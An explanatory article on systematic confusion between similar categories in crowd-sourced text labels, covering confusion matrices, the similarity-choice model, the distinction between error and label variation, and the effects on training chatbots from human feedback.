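# Systematic confusion between similar categories in crowd-sourced text labels, and its consequences for training on human feedback

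## Crowd labels, true categories and the confusion matrix

Crowd-sourced text labels are judgements about pieces of text that a company or research team collects from many people, usually online and for pay. For example, an annotator (the person who assigns the label) might mark a product review as positive or negative, or decide whether a social media post is hate speech. The labels are then used to train or test machine-learning models. Annotators confuse similar categories far more often than dissimilar ones, and they often mistake one category for the other more than the reverse. This is systematic confusion. Unlike random slips, these errors follow a pattern that a model can learn from the labels. The problem also affects chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers.

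### How a crowd labels text

For about twenty years, the best-known place to buy such labels was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that opened in late 2005. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who once lived off the work, explains that "requesters" posted small paid tasks for approved workers to complete, and that more than 500,000 people signed up over the years. Amazon set the site's closure for 30 September 2026. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Many of the new recruits are professionals. Mercor says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, 科技迷M (2026) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

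A labelling job starts with a list of categories and written instructions that define them. *GitReq* (2026), a collection of short texts about software requirements, is a careful example, though its annotators were trained teams and not an anonymous crowd. They received a definition of each category from an international standard, ten examples per category and a three-hour session. Three or four people then labelled each text independently, and a majority vote decided the label. The project discarded 2,152 texts, about a quarter of the total. Of these, 706 raised several concerns and fitted no single category, and 803 were too unclear to classify. Discarding them makes the dataset cleaner, but a model in use will still receive texts that fall between categories.

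Outsiders can seldom check how a project drew those borders. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers released their guidelines for 34.1 per cent of the tasks and reported training the annotators for 18.7 per cent. (Some of the rest may well have trained people and not mentioned it.)

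Majority voting is the usual way to turn several opinions into one label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, takes the majority of three crowd workers as the truth for each post and category. With two categories and three annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent. But voting does not correct a misreading that most of the annotators share. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree with one another while all misinterpreting the concept they are supposed to label. Agreement coefficients, which measure how far annotators agree beyond chance, can therefore be high even when the labels are wrong.

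Researchers therefore need trusted labels, which come from experts or from slow, careful checking. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers often call these "gold" labels and the crowd's majority a "silver" label. Gold labels are commonly used in hidden test questions. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes a project on recorded speech that included two items with known answers in every batch of work to catch annotators who were inattentive or cheating. Such checks matter more now that workers can hand the job to a chatbot. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers did so.

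Trusted labels are expensive, so they normally cover only a sample. Harvey and colleagues observe that a team that had the truth for every text would not need annotation. Trusted labels are also only a stand-in for the truth, which may be unknown or disputed. From here on, "true class" means the class that a trusted label would give.

### The confusion matrix

With crowd labels and trusted labels for the same texts, one can count the crowd's mistakes and make a table of which categories were mistaken for which. This kind of table comes from research on hearing. When Miller and Nicely published *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants* (1955), engineers rated telephone and radio links by the percentage of spoken words that a listener heard correctly. Miller and Nicely objected that a single percentage treats all errors as equivalent, when "mistakes are often far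 from random". They had five women take turns reading nonsense syllables such as "pa" and "ga" through noise, while the other four wrote down what they heard. The listeners had to guess if they weren't sure, much as an annotator must pick some label before moving on. Miller and Nicely called the resulting tables "confusion matrices".

One of their smaller tests used six consonants and produced 2,000 responses:

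| Spoken | Heard "pa" | Heard "ta" | Heard "ka" | Heard "ba" | Heard "da" | Heard "ga" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pa" | 117 | 58 | 115 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 316 |
| "ta" | 74 | 101 | 103 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 296 |
| "ka" | 105 | 109 | 153 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
| "ba" | 13 | 9 | 10 | 217 | 45 | 26 | 320 |
| "da" | 3 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 200 | 117 | 376 |
| "ga" | 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 147 | 94 | 308 |

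Each row of the matrix shows what listeners heard when the speaker said a particular sound. The speaker said "ka" 384 times. Listeners heard it correctly 153 times, took it for "ta" 109 times and for "pa" 105 times, and took it for one of the other three sounds only 17 times. The correct answers, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, add up to 882, or 44.1 per cent of the total. But if "pa", "ta" and "ka" count as one group and "ba", "da" and "ga" as another, listeners put 93.65 per cent of the sounds in the right group, so most of their errors were between sounds within the same group.

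In the last row, listeners heard "ga" as "da" 147 times and as "ga" only 94 times. If each listener's habits matched these pooled figures, polling more listeners would only make the wrong answer more likely to get the most votes. The confusion was also uneven, with listeners hearing "da" as "ga" in 31 per cent of cases and "ga" as "da" in 48 per cent.

Those percentages come from dividing each count by its row total, so that every row adds up to 1. Allen (2005), in *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, did this for the full sixteen-consonant data. He also split the result into a symmetric part, in which two sounds are mistaken for each other equally often, and an asymmetric remainder, which he attributed to listeners' bias towards reporting one sound over another. For "ta" the remainder was mostly under one percentage point, with a few entries near five. Similar categories are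 therefore not necessarily confused more often in one direction than the other, so this has to be checked in the data.

A confusion matrix is also specific to the people tested and the conditions they worked under. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the 1955 experiment with new data in 2005 and found similarities, but also significant differences in how well listeners recognized each feature of the sounds. One should expect at least as much variation from a new crowd or rewritten instructions.

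For text labels the layout carries over directly. Rows are true classes, columns are the labels people assign, and the entry in row *i*, column *j* is the probability that a text of true class *i* gets label *j*. (Some authors swap rows and columns.)

### An invented example

Suppose annotators read a chatbot's answers to factual questions and mark each one accurate, misleading or false. A misleading answer might contain only true sentences and still leave the reader with a wrong belief. Assume also that every annotator errs at the same rates and that each answer gets one label. The numbers in this example are made up.

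| True class | Share of answers | Label "accurate" | Label "misleading" | Label "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Misleading | 25% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| False | 15% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The annotators are good at recognising accurate answers and decent at catching false ones, but they mislabel misleading answers half the time, mostly as "accurate". The probability that they label a misleading answer "accurate" is 0.40, while the probability that they label an accurate answer "misleading" is only 0.06.

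To see what this does to a dataset, multiply each row by its share of the answers. For 10,000 answers the expected counts are:

| True class | Label "accurate" | Label "misleading" | Label "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5,520 | 360 | 120 | 6,000 |
| Misleading | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 | 2,500 |
| False | 75 | 225 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| All | 6,595 | 1,835 | 1,570 | 10,000 |

The diagonal holds 7,970 correct labels, so the overall error rate is 20.3 per cent. Almost half of the 2,030 errors are in one cell, the 1,000 misleading answers labelled "accurate". If we merged "accurate" and "misleading" into one class, as Miller and Nicely did with neighbouring categories, the share of correct labels would rise from 79.7 to 93.3 per cent.

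A project without trusted labels would see only the bottom row. Accurate answers seem to make up 65.95 per cent of the total instead of 60, and misleading ones 18.35 per cent instead of 25. False answers come out at 15.7 per cent, very close to the true 15, but only because the errors nearly cancel. The crowd puts 300 false answers in other categories and labels 370 other answers as false, so a plausible total is not evidence that the individual labels are right.

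Anyone who trains on these labels also has to read the table down a column. Of the 6,595 answers labelled "accurate", 1,000 (about 15 per cent) are misleading, whereas the 0.40 in the matrix is the share of misleading answers that are labelled accurate. The 15 per cent depends on how common each class is, so it would change if the chatbot gave more misleading answers, even with the same annotators.

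For simplicity, the matrix gives every misleading answer the same 0.40 chance of passing (class-conditional noise). In practice, subtle misleading answers presumably pass more often than clumsy ones (instance-dependent noise).

### From judgements to a trained model

Human judgements can shape a chatbot through labels like these, or through preference comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Harvey and colleagues count both as annotation. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has developers fit a reward model to the judgements. This is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for comparisons:

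P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a chance of about 73 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, without any human needing to look at them.

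Practice has moved on from this basic recipe. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes feedback from other AI models, methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, and automatically verified rewards for mathematics and code. Human judgement still matters where answers can't be checked automatically. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. According to 科技迷M, AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work. People still have to decide what counts as a good answer, and they can still confuse one kind of answer with another.

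### Same number of errors, different places

Two crowds with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. If a second crowd also got 20.3 per cent of labels wrong, like the crowd in the example, but erred equally often on every class and was equally likely to choose either wrong label (uniform noise), it would mark 5,188 of the 10,000 answers accurate. About 254 of those, or under 5 per cent, would be misleading, compared with 15 per cent for the original crowd.

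Miller and Nicely's data contain a real example of this. Listeners correctly identified 1,080 of 4,000 consonants in one condition with heavy noise, and 1,087 of 4,000 in another where a filter removed the lower frequencies, or about 27 per cent in each. But they could tell voiced consonants like "b" from voiceless ones like "p" 90 per cent of the time in the noise and only 63 per cent of the time with the filter. Guessing would give about 51 per cent.

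For a listener, it clearly matters where errors fall, even when their number is the same. In the hearing experiment, patterned errors were less harmful because a wrong answer still narrowed down what the speaker had said. But using that clue requires some knowledge of the confusion matrix. A model that takes its labels at face value doesn't have the matrix, so it trains on the 1,000 misleading answers as examples of accuracy.

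## Which categories people mix up, and why

Certain pairs of labels stand out in counts from real projects, as they do in the invented example. But a pair can have the highest count simply because annotators use both labels often.

### Emotions

In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students to choose which of eight basic emotions a speaker feels in 300 short scenes. Each scene contains an indirect remark. In one scene, a colleague asks Jamie why some slides skipped key data, and Jamie responds by offering everybody donuts. Two students chose "surprise" and one chose "anger".

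Three students judged each scene, which makes 900 pairs of judgements. The two students in a pair disagreed 608 times, most often over these emotions:

| Pair of emotions | Disagreements | Expected from label frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and surprise | 64 | about 58 |
| Sadness and surprise | 58 | about 71 |
| Anger and sadness | 44 | about 53 |

The last column shows the counts expected if students picked emotions at random, in proportion to how common each one is among the dataset's final labels. Surprise, sadness and anger make up about 61 per cent of those labels, so random picks would also produce many disagreements among them. The counts are therefore poor evidence that these three are especially easy to confuse. Chun and colleagues also used Plutchik's wheel, a diagram from psychology that puts related emotions next to each other. Neighbours on the wheel account for 31.4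 per cent of the disagreements, compared with 28.6 per cent if every pair were equally likely. Either people labelling these scenes don't confuse similar emotions much more often than dissimilar ones, or the wheel is a bad guide to which emotions seem similar.

Because the researchers compared students with one another, the counts also can't show which emotion people mistake for the other. Showing that people mistake anger for disgust, and not the reverse, requires a correct answer to check their labels against. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) had something close to one in *TEMPER*. They trained a language model to rewrite maths problems in an angry, disgusted or otherwise emotional tone, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to name the emotion. By majority vote, the workers recognised 17 of 18 disgusted problems but only 11 of 20 angry ones. They labelled three of the angry problems disgusted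 and none of the disgusted problems angry.

Three errors are weak evidence of a one-way confusion, because all three would fall on angry problems about one time in seven even if the mistake were equally likely in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, did the same task on a larger set and labelled 22 of 50 angry problems (44 per cent) as disgusted and none of 50 disgusted problems as angry. This is firmer evidence of a one-way confusion, though in a model rather than in people.

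The "right answer" here is also just the emotion that the researchers requested. One problem meant to sound angry complains about someone's "ridiculous" TikTok videos and "stupid makeup", and a reader who hears disgust in that isn't obviously wrong. A trained classifier's labels matched the requested emotion in 14 of 15 disputed cases, but the same classifier had helped to train most versions of the rewriting model.

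A lean in one direction can also disappear when the texts change. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of GPT-4, a language model. In a collection of personal accounts of emotional experiences, GPT-4 chose "sadness" for 260 accounts that people had labelled "anger", and the reverse happened for only 27. GPT-4 leaned the same way on a set of tweets, but on Reddit comments the two counts were closer and the direction was reversed. GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong when it differed from the human labels. When a new group of people judged 990 texts on which the two sources differed, they preferred GPT-4's label in 62 per cent of their votes.

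### Sentiment and customer requests

Sentiment labels have fewer categories, and the confusion usually involves the middle one, "neutral". Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students, all native speakers, label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Pairs of students disagreed between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, between "positive" and "neutral" 420 times, and between "positive" and "negative" less often than either.

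There were about 3.4 times as many negative/neutral disagreements as positive/neutral ones (the paper calls the first count "an order of magnitude larger"). Most of the gap exists because the final dataset has 1,445 negative tweets and only 520 positive ones. Negative tweets are also somewhat harder to tell from neutral ones than positive tweets are, with about 1.0 negative/neutral disagreements per negative tweet and 0.8 positive/neutral disagreements per positive tweet.

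The categories are much finer in BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 questions from bank customers. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, sorted the questions into 77 types of request and warned that some partly overlap. For example, one type covers failed attempts to add money to an account, and another covers attempts that seemed to work but the money later disappeared.

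In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) looked for mistakes in the dataset's 10,003 training questions. One program flagged 965 questions whose label did not fit what a classifier had learned from the others. A second flagged 590 that closely resembled a question with a different label. Together they flagged 1,428 questions, or 14 per cent. For instance, two customers asked how long a new card takes to arrive, but one question is labelled "card arrival" and the other "card delivery estimate".

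Ying and Thomas left checking by hand for later work, so the 14 per cent are only suspected errors. The two programs agreed on only 127 questions. Some of the flagged errors don't involve similar categories. For example, a question about how many days a new card takes is labelled "contactless not working", which looks like a slip.

### Overlapping definitions

The simplest reason annotators mix up two categories is that the instructions allow both. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 people label 58,009 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". The paper's definition of annoyance begins with "mild anger", so annotators have to decide when anger is too strong to count as annoyance. The paper defines disgust as revulsion or "strong disapproval", although disapproval is a separate category. Annotators often gave annoyance and anger to the same comments,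 and likewise nervousness and fear. Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because annotators could choose several emotions for one comment.

Definitions like these leave annotators to rely on individual words, and the same word can suggest different emotions. Dokme and colleagues think that words such as "pathetic" and "stupid" led their workers to choose disgust, whereas in GoEmotions "stupid" is one of the words most typical of annoyance.

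Some category names in BANKING77 are hard to tell apart. In *High-quality Conversational Systems*, Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues (2022) could not say how "topup transfer charge" differs from "transfer fee charged", and they suggest merging the two or dividing them differently. They also describe categories with a hidden hierarchy, such as a general "vaccine" label in a list that also has labels for the first shot, the second shot and the booster. A question about boosters fits two of these labels, so labelers need a rule for which one takes priority.

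### Missing context

Sometimes the definitions are clear but the text doesn't contain enough information to apply them. The GoEmotions annotators saw each comment without its author or forum. "Great, thanks" might be gratitude under one post and annoyance under another. Niu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that context generally brings annotators' labels closer to what speakers say they felt. Context can also introduce inconsistency, because the order in which people see texts affects their judgements.

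The Setswana tweets show how missing context could cause errors mostly in one direction. The instructions told students to mark a factual statement about a bad event as neutral and an explicit judgement as negative. According to Abdulmumin and colleagues, people often discuss politics in Setswana through irony and indirect phrasing. A student who misses the irony sees only a factual statement and chooses "neutral". To make the opposite mistake, a student would have to see criticism that isn't there. That seems less likely, but the published counts don't show the direction of the errors, so they can't confirm it.

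Something similar would explain the invented example. A misleading answer looks accurate to an annotator who doesn't know what it leaves out.

### Generic labels that absorb special cases

Many label lists include a category that is never badly wrong. Demszky and colleagues told annotators who were unsure about every emotion to choose "neutral", and that label makes up 26 per cent of the total. It therefore covers both comments without emotion and comments whose emotion annotators couldn't identify, and a model trained on it can't distinguish the two.

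A broad label can also draw annotators away from a more specific one, even when no instruction leads them to it. In BANKING77, Ackerman and colleagues found the label "card not working" on a question from a customer whose card "was declined at a restaurant". The label is accurate, but the dataset has a more specific one for declined card payments. An annotator who thinks of the broad category first may never look for the narrow one.

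The classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained on their data tended to confuse rare emotions with more common, related ones, such as grief with sadness and nervousness with fear. It never identified grief correctly, but it had very few examples of grief in its training data, so this doesn't prove that the annotators made the same mistake.

### Unequal familiarity

Annotators may fall back on the categories they know best. In GoEmotions, agreement was lowest for grief and nervousness, which are both rare. But annotators agreed fairly well on fear, which is also uncommon, and poorly on annoyance, which is common. So frequency only partly explains how well people recognise a category. Demszky and colleagues found that agreement was highest for emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude.

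Long lists make it harder to keep every category in mind. Niu and colleagues had separate groups label the same Reddit comments, choosing from a list of either 11 or 30 emotions. The people with the longer list took 25 seconds per comment instead of 18 and reported more mental effort. The average overlap between two people's choices fell from 0.29 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical choices, though some drop is inevitable when there are more options. But people felt restricted by the short list on 33.5 per cent of the comments, compared with 11.6 per cent for the long one. The experiment did not record which labels people defaulted to, so it supports the idea that long lists cause errors, but not that those errors favour familiar labels.

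### Fatigue over a long job

The Setswana students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement coefficient fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students were labelling mechanically.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within one minute of each other, the agreement coefficient was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. Speed doesn't seem to be the problem, because although the students got faster, they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

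Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who work at the same time share a similar state of mind. Their near-perfect agreement might also mean that they talked to each other, even though the software hid their labels. Timing and tiredness are hard to separate because the students drifted apart mainly in the later batches, when they had assignments and exams. Giving each student the tweets in a different order would help to distinguish the effects of timing and tiredness. Disagreement between negative and neutral was the most common kind from the start, and all kinds later increased. Fatigue thus seems to have increased existing confusions without creating a new one.

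### How one-sided errors arise

Similarity alone can't explain why people mistake one category for another more often than the reverse. Such lopsided errors aren't peculiar to text: Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, found them in crowd labels for photographs. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed a formula in the late 1950s and early 1960s that separates the two ingredients. It is known as the similarity-choice model:

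P(label *j* | class *i*) = *b*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *b*ₖ*s*ᵢₖ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between classes *i* and *j*. It is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when *i* and *j* are the same class. The term *b*ⱼ is the annotator's readiness to use label *j*. When the true class is *i*, label *j* has weight *b*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, and the probability that the annotator chooses it is that weight divided by the sum of the weights of all labels.

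Suppose the specific label "declined card payment" and the generic label "card not working" have a similarity of 0.5, and annotators use the generic label twice as readily, so *b* is 1 for the specific label and 2 for the generic one.

- For a question about a declined payment, the special label has weight 1 × 1 = 1 and the generic label has weight 2 × 0.5 = 1. Annotators choose the generic label 50 per cent of the time.
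- For a question about a card that doesn't work, the generic label has weight 2 × 1 = 2 and the special label has weight 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Annotators choose the special label 0.5/2.5 = 20 per cent of the time.

If annotators used both labels equally readily, each mistake would happen one time in three. The similarity is the same in both directions, so the difference between 50 and 20 per cent comes entirely from how readily annotators use each label.

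One can also calculate the similarity and relative readiness from the label rates. For each class, one divides the rate of the mistake by the rate of the correct label, which in the example gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The square root of their product is the similarity, 0.5, and the square root of their ratio is the relative readiness, 2.

In Miller and Nicely's hearing experiment, the same steps give "da" and "ga" a similarity of 0.96, which means listeners could barely tell them apart. They were also about 1.6 times as ready to report "da". In the invented example, the similarity between "accurate" and "misleading" is only 0.23, so annotators can often tell the two kinds of answer apart, but they are 3.5 times as ready to say "accurate".

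### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes that annotators' readiness to use a label is the same whatever text they are reading. With three classes, this can be tested by multiplying the chances of three mistakes that form a cycle ("ba" heard as "da", "da" as "ga", "ga" as "ba") and comparing the result with the product for the reverse cycle. If the model is right, the two products must be equal. For Miller and Nicely's three sounds they differ by a factor of 1.3, which is well within chance. In the invented matrix they differ by a factor of four. Its annotators prefer "accurate" to "misleading" by 3.5 to 1 but to "false" by only 1.7 to 1, although they use "misleading" and "false" about equally readily, and no single set of *b* values can produce all three ratios.

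Near-duplicate labels cause another problem. As *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) explains, Luce's theory requires that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen stay the same whatever other options are available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that this fails when one option is almost a copy of another. Suppose the bank adds a second label that means practically the same as "declined card payment". A declined payment now has three labels with weight 1, so the generic label's predicted share drops from 50 to 33 per cent. But an annotator who thinks of the generic label first would presumably still choose it half the time and split the rest between the two copies.

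*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematics paper that uses Luce's theory, reports widespread dissatisfaction with this part of it. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) treats this part as something to test whenever people pick the item most similar to a target. For label lists with many near-copies, such as BANKING77, it would be unwise to reuse estimates of *b* and *s* after changing the list.

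Like the invented matrix, the model also gives every text in a class the same error rates. If annotators label declined payments "card not working" 50 per cent of the time, each such question could have a 50 per cent chance of being mislabelled. Alternatively, half of the questions could mention a broken card reader and mislead every annotator, while the rest mislead none. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but two annotators working independently would agree on only half of the questions in the first case and on all of them in the second.

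## Error, ambiguity and difference of opinion

A confusion matrix counts every label that differs from the trusted one as an error. But an annotator can have good reasons for an unexpected label, and mistakes can have different causes. The cause affects what a project should do next, because clearer instructions may correct a misunderstanding but won't settle a dispute about what counts as offensive.

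### Four reasons for an unexpected label

A slip is a label that the annotator would correct on a second look, without learning anything new. In a systematic confusion, the annotator misapplies a category and would keep doing so on similar texts until someone pointed out the rule or fact they were missing. A text is ambiguous when its wording or the category definitions allow two labels, and one careful person could accept either. In a difference of opinion, two annotators choose different labels because they hold different values or read the text differently. Each stands by their own label after hearing the other's reasons, and no rule or fact settles the disagreement.

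Natural language inference, a common task in language research, provides examples of most of these. Annotators read a short text and a statement, and decide whether the text makes the statement definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral").

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain each label, and one of the labels is a clear slip. The text says that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there. The statement says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked the statement as both false, with a sensible reason, and true, with a reason that seems to belong to a different text. The annotator rejected the second reason when shown it again at least a month later.

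The labels for a text about a woman on a bench wearing headphones look more like systematic confusion. Three of five annotators had judged it definitely true that she was listening to music, though people also wear headphones for phone calls. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for the same text, and 93 of them were "neutral". Annotators who treat a likely conclusion as certain in one text will probably do so in others, although this example alone can't prove that they do.

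Another of their texts describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, paired with the statement that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty annotators chose "entailment" and fifty chose "neutral". The instructions don't specify whether gliding counts as falling, so both labels seem to fit.

Annotators can disagree because their values differ. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites an earlier finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about which posts are hate speech. If the definition leaves the threshold to the annotator, more facts about the post won't resolve that disagreement.

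Some labels are hard to sort this way. In another text from VariErr NLI, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement to be judged is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but later took it back, which suggests a slip. Yet two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. The text gives only a lowest price and doesn't rule out $5, so those two may share a confusion. Or they may take "5 or 6 cents" as a hint about the normal price, which is a defensible reading. Four people's yes-or-no judgements can't show which explanation is right.

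### Coin flips on hard items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many agreed labels are unreliable. They assume that items are either easy, in which case all annotators agree, or hard, in which case each annotator chooses a label independently at random. Every disagreement must come from a hard item, but annotators can also agree on hard items by chance. If they agree on a hard item with probability *p*, then *d* disagreements imply about *dp*/(1 − *p*) hard items among the agreements.

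Suppose two people sort 1,000 items into two equally common categories and agree on 900. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.8, which researchers usually take as a sign of good data. If both people label hard items as if by flipping a fair coin, they agree on about half of them, so the 100 disagreements imply about 100 more hard items among the 900 agreements, or 11 per cent. The true number could be higher by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that one has to allow for up to 125 such items, or 13.8 per cent of the agreed labels, to be 95 per cent confident. If the hard items have right answers, about half of these labels would be correct.

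More annotators help, because several people guessing at random seldom all choose the same label. A third annotator would cut the 13.8 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa could be about 0.64, which many projects would consider too low, yet at most 5 per cent of those 660 labels would be noise.

Systematic confusion breaks the coin-flip assumption. The model allows loaded coins, so an annotator may favour one category on hard items, but it estimates the loading from the disagreements, which can't reveal a bias that both annotators share. Suppose each of two annotators picks category A for 80 per cent of hard items. When they disagree, each is the one who picked A about half the time, so both coins look fair. But the annotators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of hard items, so 100 disagreements imply about 212 agreements by coin flip, rather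 than the 100 that fair coins would imply. Nearly 24 per cent of the agreed labels are noise, and almost all of that noise favours category A.

The problem is worse if the same texts mislead every annotator, because their errors are then no longer independent. Suppose that in the invented example every annotator mislabels the same 2,030 of the 10,000 answers in the same way. Any two annotators then agree on every answer, and the model estimates practically no noise, although about a fifth of the labels are wrong.

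Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would keep hard items out of the data used to test algorithms, because current theory can't determine their correct labels. They expect better theories to settle some of these labels. Other researchers doubt that every hard item has one correct label.

### Disagreement as information

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. When a dataset stores only one label per text, developers train and grade models against that label, which Plank argues throws away information about how people understand language.

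The headphones and parachute texts come from ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues' collection of 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. In two of its three parts, where items originally had five labels each, the new majority label differed from the old one for 25 and 32 per cent of items. These figures are high partly because Nie and colleagues had picked items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. The changed items make up 3.8 and 5.1 per cent of the full datasets they came from.

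To limit carelessness, Nie and colleagues blocked people who did badly on hidden test questions. The remaining annotators levelled off at about 92 per cent correct. The seven votes for "entailment" on the headphones text are therefore about what slips alone would produce, but slips can't explain the fifty out of 100 on the parachute text. Everyone may have been torn, or half may have been firmly convinced of each reading, and the results would look the same either way because each person voted only once.

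For subjective tasks, majority voting can make labels less consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two posts that contain the same phrase but are labelled by different people. If most annotators of one post find the phrase offensive and most annotators of the other don't, the majority labels contradict each other, even though every annotator may be consistent. The researchers therefore trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and took a vote among the outputs. On hate speech and six emotions, it predicted the human majority at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. Its outputs also disagreed most where people did, which could help a moderator decide which posts to check by hand. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) extends this approach to the reasons annotators give, using the VariErr data. However, a model of one annotator can learn that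 person's habitual mistakes along with their opinions.

Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, try to recover minority views from datasets with only a few labels per text by pooling texts with similar wording or similar patterns of labels. They warn that abusers often disguise an insult so that it seems unintended, and that majority voting erases the labels of the few annotators who notice. This is a good reason to keep minority labels, but it does not show that there is no right answer. Whether the person who posted the text meant to offend is a matter of fact, and in such cases the majority gets it wrong.

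Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go furthest by calling for variation to be preserved as an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They cite a finding that people disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples in two collections of preference comparisons, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

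### When a fact or a rule settles the matter

Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for a question such as what the capital of Italy is. In the invented example, an answer that gives the wrong capital is false whatever the annotators think. Annotators who pass a misleading answer because they don't know what it leaves out are also mistaken, rather than offering another perspective. A model that preserved the full spread of their labels would repeat their mistake and call 40 per cent of misleading answers accurate.

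When more than one label is defensible, a rule can make one of them correct. A bank that has to send each request to one department can decide that declined payments always get the specific label. "Card not working" is then an error, even though it is accurate. In the Setswana project, the instruction to mark factual statements about bad events as neutral had the same effect. Without it, a student who called such a tweet negative would have had a defensible opinion. "Misleading" also needs a rule, since someone has to decide how likely a reader must be to draw the wrong conclusion. Without one, some of the apparent errors in that row of the matrix are differences of opinion.

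A single decision doesn't require deleting the other views. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

Classifying a label as an error also doesn't establish how much harm it does. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) repeats the common view that mistaking a category for a neighbouring one is less harmful than other errors. That is reasonable for adjacent points on a scale, such as mild and moderate anger, but it is a poor guide to the invented example, where the label "misleading" exists to catch answers that look accurate.

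### Attempts to separate error from variation

Each dataset has to be checked to establish whether its differing labels are signal or noise, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) assumes neither in advance. For VariErr NLI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to find out by asking the annotators. Four people labelled 500 texts and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it for that text rejects their own reason.

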